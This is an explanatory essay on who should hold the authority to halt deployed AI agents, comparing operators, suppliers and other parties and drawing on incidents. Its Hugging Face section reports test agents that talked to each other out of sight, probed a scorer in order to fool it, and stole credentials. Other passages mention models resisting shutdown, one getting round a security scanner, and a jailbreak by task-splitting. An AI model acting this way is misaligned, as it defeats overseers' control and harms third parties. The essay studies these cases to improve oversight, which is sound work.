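# Who should hold the authority to halt a deployed autonomous AI system

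## What it takes to halt a running AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Organisations use agents to write software, deal with customers and buy supplies. When a running agent starts doing harm, someone has to interrupt it. A halt is the interruption of a running system, in whole or in part. Declining to release a system is a different decision. Stop authority is the recognised right to order or carry out a halt, and who should hold it is an open question.

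The obvious candidate to hold the authority is the operator, the organisation or person running the deployed system ("deployer" in EU law). Another is the supplier, the company that makes the model and usually runs it for others ("provider" in EU law). The supplier can stop a customer's use by cancelling the customer's keys, account or connection, which is called access revocation. A government agency could also hold the power, as could the people who use the system or happen to be near it. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together, and a threshold rule extends this to any k of n named parties, such as three directors out of five. A circuit breaker halts the system without human action when a measured value crosses a limit that someone set in advance. Several of these parties can also share the power. How well each option would work depends a good deal on the technical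 steps involved in a halt, most of which are obscured by the term "kill switch".

### From a request to an action

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide co-written with five partner agencies, lists the parts of an agent as a large language model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. The model by itself only takes in and puts out text, which matters for halting because other software has to carry out its requests. In an example from Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), the model requests that an email be sent, but nothing goes out unless a program with access to the email account acts on the request. This program is ordinary software, often called the harness. It sends the model a description of the task, reads the reply, carries out any request that its settings allow, and returns the result to the model for the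 next step. It can carry out these requests because it holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts. The agent's behavior therefore depends on more than how well the model is trained. *Trustworthy agents* (2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions.

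Perez concludes from this design that conventional measures, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, will stop the program whatever the model produces, because the program is conventional software.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a halt should not depend on the agent's cooperation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports that asking an agent to stop mid-task worked 23% of the time, while an interceptor in the surrounding program worked in all 120 trials. The interceptor's result follows from its design and holds only for a program that the operator controls. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) want developers to build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

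### Six places to stop an ordering agent

Suppose a catering company uses an agent to track its stock and buy ingredients. The agent runs on a rented cloud server and calls an AI supplier's model over the internet. One night it confuses cases with single jars, and every order is twelve times too large. By the time anyone notices, forty orders have gone out and the vendors have charged for them. Six more are in a purchasing platform's queue, a scheduled job will reorder at 5 a.m., and a helper agent it started has its own key for booking deliveries. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a system like this, without calling the list exhaustive, and adds in a footnote the channel through which a group of agents communicates.

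The supplier normally controls the model. If it stops the model producing output for the caterer, the agent composes no further orders. But the program may still carry out requests the model produced earlier, and the six queued orders also go through.

The caterer itself can act on the tool interfaces, the connections through which the program reaches other systems. Its most direct option is to cancel the program's key to the purchasing platform. Perez warns that a program refused at one tool may retry, substitute another or take a different route, and an agent that still has an email account and a card number can order by email. The helper agent's key also keeps working, because it is separate.

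Either the caterer or the cloud company can end the whole cycle of request and action by switching off the program's server. But somebody can start the program again elsewhere, and a cloud service set to restart failed programs will do so automatically. If the timer for the 5 a.m. job runs on another machine, the job will still start.

The model's servers are usually the supplier's to control. Taking them down cuts off the caterer and every other customer they serve. The caterer's program keeps running, with its tool calls already issued, and will carry on with another company's model if its settings allow. (An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own machines controls these servers, and the model, itself.)

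Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the controller of the processors beneath the servers. For now that is mostly a proposal, since export controls govern who may acquire advanced chips but don't apply to chips already running. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 a chip that works only with a valid "operating license". Withdrawing the licence could stop the processors behind the caterer's agent and everything else running on them, but it would leave the program and the queue intact.

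The data centre or the electricity company controls the power supply. A power cut stops only the machines in one place. It may also corrupt the logs the caterer needs to identify which orders were wrong.

None of these halts reverses the forty paid orders, so someone has to call the vendors. Casper and colleagues assign the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the operator, the platform company or both. To prevent further damage, the caterer has to combine several halts by cancelling both keys, deleting the scheduled job, stopping the server, and persuading the purchasing platform to empty a queue that the caterer cannot reach.

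### Knowing that it has stopped

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token (a kind of credential) and sees the program exit. A remote worker process still completes the transaction, because a queue had accepted the message earlier. The confirmation shows only that one service accepted a request to cancel, the revocation only that one credential no longer works, and the exit only that one program ended.

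Their remedy adds a barrier at the service that would finally accept the action. It also reports each halt as stopped, not stopped or indeterminate, so a timeout never counts as success. In their tests, an already scheduled action got through when the controller only cancelled the task or only revoked the agent's authority at its source, but the barrier blocked it. The suite has only seventeen cases and uses no outside services, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often real halts let actions through.

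Off-the-shelf stop controls have a related gap. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Five have an approval gate, which pauses the agent until a person says yes or no. In all five, the gate paused only its own branch of the work. Another action in the same step still went ahead, so a payment could go out while the person was deciding. Khan also found actions taking effect after a framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

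It is less clear how much this matters in daily use. When live models drove unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked, but on more natural benchmark tasks the models made their changes one at a time and the gap stayed latent. Khan's repair is again an external gate, and it works only if every outside action passes through it.

### Narrow and broad halts

A halt can stop a single task or account, or withdraw a whole model from all users. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji sort interventions into levels, from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications networks through which AI systems act. Each level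 has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown order even if they neither developed nor own the technology.

Feldgoise and colleagues find both narrow and broad ways to halt an AI system at every level, although halts often get broader closer to the hardware. Someone can block one network address or disconnect many, and switch off a single chip or a whole data centre. Because broad halts do more collateral damage, they suggest looking for the least disruptive one that will work. Stopping a malicious customer of a commercial model might mean filtering the customer's address or restricting access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its container without its operator knowing may take several broad halts and much more coordination.

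Sometimes no narrow halt is available. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The caterer would face a small version of this problem if its helper agent also booked deliveries for another department. Deleting a shared worker destroys legitimate work, as Zhu and Wang point out, but leaving it running may let it keep acting on the halted agent's authority.

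### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped system can remain without causing further harm. EU law requires high-risk AI systems to be able to halt in a safe state but, as Perez notes, never defines the term. He points out that even an escalator's emergency stop can injure riders. Suddenly shutting off a chemical plant can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic leak, because only the controlled process contains its hot, pressurised, reacting substances, so operators shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards therefore distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop that removes power only afterwards.

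The security framework *enclawed* (2026), designed for personal AI assistants, avoids killing an agent in mid-action because forced termination can leave shared data half changed. Instead, it checks for a stop order between actions, which delays the halt until the current action finishes.

If the server goes down after a vendor has charged the caterer's card but before the program has recorded the order, the stock list still shows a shortage and a restarted agent may buy again. Khan measured a similar problem in LangGraph, where resuming a paused run can repeat an action from before the pause, while three other frameworks kept the completed work.

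TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes two gentler options than a hard stop: a quarantine, which suspends a session or a queue of transactions without crashing the agent, and a rollback, which may return files and databases to a known safe state. A rollback would restore the caterer's own records but not the vendors'. Even a clean halt can disrupt work, because a kitchen that relies on the agent is left with nobody to order breakfast.

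### Five jobs, and the gap between right and ability

"Kill switch" also treats as one job what may be five jobs done by different people: noticing that something is wrong, deciding that it warrants a halt, ordering the halt, carrying it out, and permitting a restart. In the caterer's case, a vendor's clerk may notice first, after seeing an order for 4,800 jars. The kitchen manager decides that a halt is needed, the head of purchasing orders it, and an engineer with the cloud password carries it out. Before the system runs again, someone with restart authority, the right to permit a restart, must be satisfied that the unit error is gone.

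Noticing that something is wrong can be the slow part of halting an AI system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker gains the broad privileges of a procurement agent. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection is delayed.

Companies and governments divide the work of halting an AI system in various ways. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI overhauled its response system. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and, according to Axios, the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. By making a pause the default, the company has made part of the decision in advance. Under a bill in the US Congress, a federal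 department would give the order and the company would disable or throttle its own systems, as the German broadcaster DW explained in July 2026.

Stop authority is the right to halt a system, and capacity to halt is the technical ability to make a halt take effect. Different people often hold the two. The cloud company's night engineer could switch off the caterer's server in a minute but has no right to, while the head of purchasing has the right but lacks the password. Perez adds that the person best placed to see the danger, like the vendor's clerk, may have neither. He does not think one party must hold both, since a regulator can order a firm to use a control that the firm maintains, but somebody has to connect the authority to the capacity in advance. In his count of some 1,400 recorded incidents, which of the two is missing varies with the kind of harm. The capacity may even lie abroad.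 Lawfare observed in July 2026 that a European-owned service may run on American chips, software and models.

### How the holder of the power can fail

Anyone with the authority to halt an AI system can fail to stop one that should be stopped (a missed halt) or stop one that should keep running (a false halt). A caterer makes a false halt, for example, by shutting down its system over a huge order that turns out to be for a wedding.

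Capture and coercion are different kinds of failure from honest misjudgement. Capture occurs when the holder of a power starts using it for a private, commercial or political interest, as when a supplier cuts off a customer for becoming a competitor. Coercion occurs when someone uses threats or pressure to force the holder to use the power or leave it unused, as when a manager threatens to sack the engineer if the agent goes down before the end of the quarter.

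A single point of failure is one person, device or channel whose failure defeats the whole arrangement. If only one engineer has the password to a caterer's cloud server and that engineer is on a plane, the caterer cannot switch off the server until the plane lands. Giving a second engineer the password solves this, but it also gives anyone who wants to misuse the power to shut it down a second person to threaten.

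## One accountable person at the organisation running the system

In the simplest arrangement, one person at the operator has the authority to halt the system, and everybody knows who that person is. At the catering company this would be the head of purchasing, who would first need to be given the cloud password.

The operator has a strong claim to this authority because it sees the orders, the logs and the bank balance as they change, while the supplier sees only the text that passes through its model. The operator already holds the credentials and controls the server, so it can halt the system in seconds, without anyone having to ring another company at night and prove who they are. It also knows what a halt will disrupt, which a government official would have to ring to find out. For example, the head of purchasing knows that Saturday's wedding needs its delivery by six and that the napkins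 can wait.

The reason for naming one person comes from research on shared responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Students in the second group could suppose that somebody else had already gone for help. If the halt procedure names one person, that person has no reason to assume somebody else will act.

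The EU's AI Act similarly requires operators of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It does not require a single overseer, and it does not bar an overseer from working for the manager whose targets depend on the system. This conflict of interest is the obvious weakness of the arrangement, and rocket ranges have dealt with it for decades.

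### An officer outside the launch team

When a rocket takes off from a US government range, a range safety officer tracks its flight and can destroy it by radio if it strays. The officer has traditionally belonged to the military organisation that runs the range, so they neither built the rocket nor earn anything from delivering its satellite.

Most of the decision is made before launch, when analysts work out where debris would fall and draw lines on a map that the rocket's predicted impact point must not cross. During the flight, the officer watches that point on a display. If it reaches a line, the officer sends one command to arm the explosive charges on the rocket and another to fire them. The charges and the receivers for these commands are separate from the rocket's guidance system, so a guidance fault does not disable them.

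Range safety officers have used this power. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its two solid-fuel boosters kept flying out of control. The range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later. In September 2021 the range at Vandenberg in California destroyed Firefly Aerospace's first Alpha rocket about two and a half minutes into flight, after the rocket lost an engine and then went out of control.

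An AI operator could copy the independence fairly easily by giving the authority to halt the system to a safety or security officer who reports to the board and loses no bonus when the system is down. US rules for commercial space launches already require a similar role inside the company. The launch operator must appoint a safety official who can examine the whole operation and has direct access to the mission director.

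The lines on the map are harder to copy. The officer only has to know where the impact point is, not decide whether the mission is worth saving. Nobody has drawn such lines for a purchasing agent, whose order of 4,800 jars may be a mistake or may be for a wedding. An agent may also run for months, whereas a rocket flight is over in minutes. If the lines are exact enough, a person may no longer be needed to apply them, and many rockets now carry a computer that does so.

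### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI had nearly every advantage an operator can have. It had built the models, was running the agents itself, and had security staff on call. It was testing the agents, not running them for customers. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find working attacks on software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the open internet.

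METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what a large group of AI agents had done at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal service for software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed, but that together the actions opened a path into Hugging Face's systems.

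Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an automated pipeline that uses language models to sort security signals flagged the intrusion by connecting several of them. The company's staff then closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Perez points out that they did this without knowing where the attack came from. They could shut the agents out of Hugging Face's systems but could not stop them at the source. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended then.

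OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders linked to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
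| 5 July | An outage of the package service, with signs that someone had taken it over | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of the attack | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
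| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Connected its own agents to the attack |

The June entry is the most damaging to the operator's case. The responders had correctly identified which test the activity came from and that the agents were using the package service to talk to each other. They could have stopped the run but judged that they didn't need to. In July, by contrast, the people who let the tests resume did not understand what another team had seen in May. Someone at the operator may "see the system", but that helps little if someone else makes the decision.

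During the delay on 19 July, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first halts, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, took full control of a server and created an administrator account. OpenAI had shut down the known work involving that family of models by 23 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since identified. OpenAI had taken nine days from the first breach of Hugging Face, and four from the public disclosure, to trace the attack to its own agents.

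A defender of the operator can reply that this was an unusual test, without the protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The defender can add that OpenAI's failure to make clear who decides is a fault in one company's procedures and can be fixed. Both replies are fair, but most operators have far fewer security staff than OpenAI, and some, such as catering companies, have none.

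### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a process that begins with software detectors. They inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If a critical security boundary has probably been broken, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. OpenAI wants the teams to determine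 conclusively within the next 30 minutes whether the alarm is false. They may also end the experiment outright.

The important change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. In June, staff let a run continue because they thought they understood it, which would not be enough under the new rule. If the 19 July alert had ranked among the most severe, the pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

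OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says the company has extended similar monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, written for developers, explains that the monitor can stop a conversation by itself and warns that it may miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

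The process, at least in these documents, doesn't make any one person responsible for halting the system. OpenAI pages three teams, one of which presumably wants its experiment to finish, and the technical report still lists "decision rights" among the things to clarify. The teams are in a similar position to the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, who were less likely to help when they believed others had also heard the emergency. Making a pause the default helps, because disagreement among the responders should then end in a halt, but somebody still has to carry it out. OpenAI is working on software to end a test when nobody answers the page, and its stated goal for severe cases is fully automatic shutdown.

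OpenAI has shown that it will stop its own systems even when this disrupts its work. According to its account of another long-running model, it paused internal use of that model after several incidents, including one in which the model took steps to get round a security scanner. It also suspended some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But monitoring on this scale is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and a small operator would have to buy the service, probably from its supplier.

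If every step takes as long as OpenAI allows, about an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, and some systems can ruin their operator in less time than that.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its automated order system bought and sold shares nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, described what happened in an October 2013 order.

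A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new code. The new code reused an old software switch, and on the missed server that switch still activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using years before. Power Peg sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one. Because of an earlier change to the software, it no longer registered when the larger order was complete, so it kept sending small orders. Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

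Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails warning of an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and people generally did not read them. Once trading began, an enormous position built up in one of the firm's accounts, but that account combined trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the position had come from. Knight's main risk display relied entirely on a person watching it. It did not show each account's limit, so the viewer had to know it already, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

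The trading continued because the technology team was trying to find the fault without stopping the system. The Commission found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff in such an incident. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse.

Those who favour giving the operator this authority treat Knight mostly as an argument for naming one person to hold it. The engineers' instinct was to diagnose the fault, and no one had the separate job of asking whether the system should be running in the meantime. An officer instructed to disconnect it whenever nobody could explain a growing position might have ended the episode in minutes. Disconnecting would also have left customers' orders waiting, which is a decent reason for a firm like Knight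 to write the instruction before an emergency. But the officer would still have been relying on the same slow display, and people are not very good at monitoring displays.

### Watching a system that is usually right

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A person overseeing an AI purchasing agent has a duller task, because weeks may pass without a problem to catch.

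Automated help brings a further problem called automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flying task. Some volunteers had only their gauges, which were always correct. Others also had a computer aid that was usually correct. When the aid missed events that the gauges showed, volunteers with the aid noticed 59% of them, while those without it noticed 97%. The result is relevant to arrangements like OpenAI's, in which staff learn of most trouble from a monitor and can easily assume that nothing is wrong when it raises no alert.

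A person who notices a problem may still fail to act on it. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, meaning the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up when it passes a set height. The pilots can see the instruments, control the aircraft and have clear authority to act. Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies aviation accidents, reported in 2017 that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches.

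This is probably the best evidence against relying on a named person, but it should be read carefully. An airliner has two pilots, so the figure does not describe people overseeing a system alone, and adding a second person evidently does not solve the problem. Most unstable approaches also end in a normal landing. A pilot who breaks the rule and lands safely concludes that the rule is too strict and becomes slightly more willing to break it again. Similarly, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June saw no disaster that week.

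The Foundation's remedies include limits that pilots find realistic and a promise that nobody will be punished for going around. An AI operator could adopt both. It could also keep the watcher's shifts short and mix fake faults in with the real ones, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. Short shifts and fake faults would help the watcher stay attentive, and the promise of no punishment would make them less afraid to halt the system. But none of this would reduce the commercial pressure on the person deciding, which is why the independent version of the role is better.

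### A halt on the last day at work

One person can also stop something that should have kept running. On 2 November 2017, President Trump's Twitter account, which had more than 40 million followers, disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter first blamed an employee's error, then said a customer support worker had deactivated the account on their last day.

The worker, a contractor, later told the technology site TechCrunch that it had been a mistake. Somebody had reported the account near the end of the contractor's final shift, and the contractor had started deactivating it and gone home without expecting the deactivation to go through. Whichever version is right, one fairly junior person could deactivate a head of state's account without anyone else's agreement.

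The Twitter case involved an account, not an AI system, but an operator's staff hold the same kind of power over an agent. The usual reply to the objection is that accountability restrains them, but there was little to restrain anyone at Twitter. The contractor was one of many people technically able to deactivate accounts, was nobody's designated decision-maker, and was already leaving, so the threat of losing the job meant nothing. An operator that takes the idea of a named officer seriously would let only that officer and a deputy halt the system, and would revoke each person's access on the day they resign.

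That would prevent most halts by employees on their last day, and the deputy can act when the officer is unavailable. But an engineer who notices a problem at night has to wake one of them to halt the system. Whether the delay is justified depends on how easily the operator can reverse a mistaken halt. Twitter restored the account in 11 minutes with little lasting effect, while Knight lost about $10 million a minute because nobody disconnected its system. If a system restarts cleanly, its operator should worry more about an officer halting it too late than too soon.

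## The model's supplier cutting off access

A large AI supplier has software checking requests at all hours, including at three in the morning, when the caterer may have nobody on duty. The supplier can cut off a customer without first reaching the customer's officer or persuading a manager who has targets to meet. Suppliers do this often. Anthropic (2026), for example, counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Few of those bans can have involved a runaway agent, but a supplier would use the same system to stop one.

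### How a supplier cuts off a customer

Each request that an operator's program sends to the model includes a key that identifies the customer, and the supplier's servers check this key before passing the request on. The supplier can cut off access by marking the key as invalid, after which the servers answer requests with an error message. The change normally takes seconds or minutes to reach every server that checks keys. Temporary tokens, which some services issue after a login, can work for longer because a server may accept one until it expires, often an hour after issue.

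Cancelling one key leaves the customer's other programs running, so it suits cases where someone has stolen a key. It does little against a customer who is misusing the model, because the customer can create another key almost at once. To stop that customer, the supplier has to suspend the account, which disables all its keys and logins. Anthropic did this in April 2026 to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company with more than 60 accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the staff's daily work relied on the conversation histories and integrations in those accounts as well as on the model.

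A supplier can also block a pattern of use. Feldgoise and colleagues mention blocking particular harnesses. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complain that Google disabled their accounts soon after they connected its models to outside agent tools. Suppliers can also filter requests by subject. Perez explains that Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model behind classifiers that sent any request touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Building a filter takes longer than cancelling a key, but a running filter acts on each request as it arrives.

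The broadest measure is to withdraw a model from everyone. Anthropic did this with two models in June 2026 on a US government order. According to a headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

All these measures leave the operator's program running, and the caterer's queued orders and 5 a.m. job stay in place. Careful operators also set the program to switch to a second supplier's model at the first error, so that an outage doesn't stop their work. The same switch keeps the system working when the first supplier cuts off access to halt it.

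### Attacks on many targets at once

Deliberate misuse is suppliers' best argument for holding the power to cut off access. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers got into a handful of them, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

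Each victim could see at most the attack on its own network. Anthropic could connect the attacks because they all ran through accounts on its service. It banned the accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and brought in the authorities. The bans required no court order or help from the country where the attackers worked, and they did not have to affect other customers. A supplier can also learn about misuse from outside its own systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its detection tools.

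The investigation took ten days, however, and Claude worked much faster. In one sequence, it went from scanning a target to gaining a foothold inside the network in one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. The attackers avoided detection at first by telling Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. They also seem to have handed lasting access to victims' networks to other teams. In one data theft, Claude created a hidden user account on the victim's system, and banning the attackers from Claude would not remove it.

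Stolen keys make it harder for the supplier to cut off an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. To the supplier, those requests appeared to come from the key's rightful owner. Cancelling the key would also have stopped the owner's programs until somebody installed a new one. In one break-in, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

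Cancelling a key is quick, but days or weeks can pass before the supplier knows which key to cancel. Anthropic caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they don't show how many it missed. In a separate study of attackers' techniques, Anthropic (2026) had enough detail to analyse 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

The supplier will find it even harder to recognise when an honest customer's agent is malfunctioning. The supplier might notice the agent repeating itself or trying to get round a refusal, but nothing in the caterer's order for 4,800 jars suggests a crime, and only the caterer knows how many jars the kitchen needs.

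### Cutting off competitors

Suppliers also cut off customers who have harmed nobody. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3 model capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Kaplan also blamed a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

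Windsurf coped fairly well with the cut. It had some capacity for the same models through other hosts, let users connect with their own Anthropic keys, and lowered the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. By 16 July, after OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had fallen through, its paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. The alternatives that protected Windsurf's customers from a commercial dispute would be equally available to an operator whose agent was doing harm, unless the other hosts and suppliers cut that operator off too.

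On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which Anthropic called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that its use was standard in the industry and allowed for comparisons and safety improvements. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar, so the halt was narrower than the first announcement suggested.

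Both decisions may be reasonable for a business, but the company that judges whether a customer is dangerous also competes with some of its customers. Kaplan gave the commercial reason openly, but a supplier that wanted to hide a commercial reason could cite its terms of service, and the customer would struggle to prove the real motive.

### Sanctions against a refinery

The law can require a supplier to cut off a customer, though it isn't always clear whose law applies. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that employees lost their official email and the company data they needed for daily operations. Nayara runs India's third-largest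 refinery and about 6,600 filling stations.

Nayara complained that Microsoft's "abrupt and unilateral" suspension of services kept it from its own data and from products whose licences it had fully paid for (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It turned to the Indian email provider Rediff and asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services. Microsoft restored them two days after the court issued a notice, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Microsoft said it was still discussing continuity of service with the EU.

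Nayara was unusual in having an outside body to turn to, and it got its services back quickly after doing so, though even two days without email is a long time for a refinery. But it had a contract, lawyers and a court willing to act at short notice. A small company cut off in the same way might have had to wait much longer.

### War and surveillance

The most serious allegation against a supplier concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starlink is not an AI system, but SpaceX can switch off a customer's terminal much as an AI supplier can cancel a customer's access key. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Musk had ordered the service shut off over part of Ukraine's Kherson region during a Ukrainian offensive in autumn 2022. He reportedly feared that it might provoke a Russian nuclear response.

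Front-line units lost their connections, which disabled drones and disrupted artillery, and a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that the outage helped defeat an attempt to encircle Russian troops. Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* notes that Ukraine still liberated the city of Kherson that November, and that Musk had earlier denied ever disabling terminals. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*. If Reuters' sources are right, one executive abroad made a military decision for a country at war, but the evidence is too thin to settle whether he did.

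The record is much clearer for February 2026, when SpaceX cut off terminals that Russian troops were using in Ukraine. Reports of smuggled terminals had appeared in 2024, but Ukraine and SpaceX acted only after Russia began mounting them on attack drones at the end of 2025. Kolomychenko (2026) explains in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* that Ukraine listed the terminals to keep, partly to protect its own soldiers who were using unofficial ones, and SpaceX disabled the rest. SpaceX also shuts down any terminal that travels faster than 90 kilometres an hour, to stop drones from using them.

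Russian soldiers soon looked for ways around the cutoff, such as recruiting Ukrainians to register terminals for them. Kolomychenko expects the Russian army to communicate more slowly and coordinate less well, but he doesn't expect its command to collapse, because it still has radios and cables. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre, dates the cutoff to 5 February and says it worsened Russian communications.

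A supplier that serves only customers on an approved list does not have to find every customer who might misuse its model, provided that somebody reliable keeps the list. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. This would be much harder to do for a model with millions of ordinary users.

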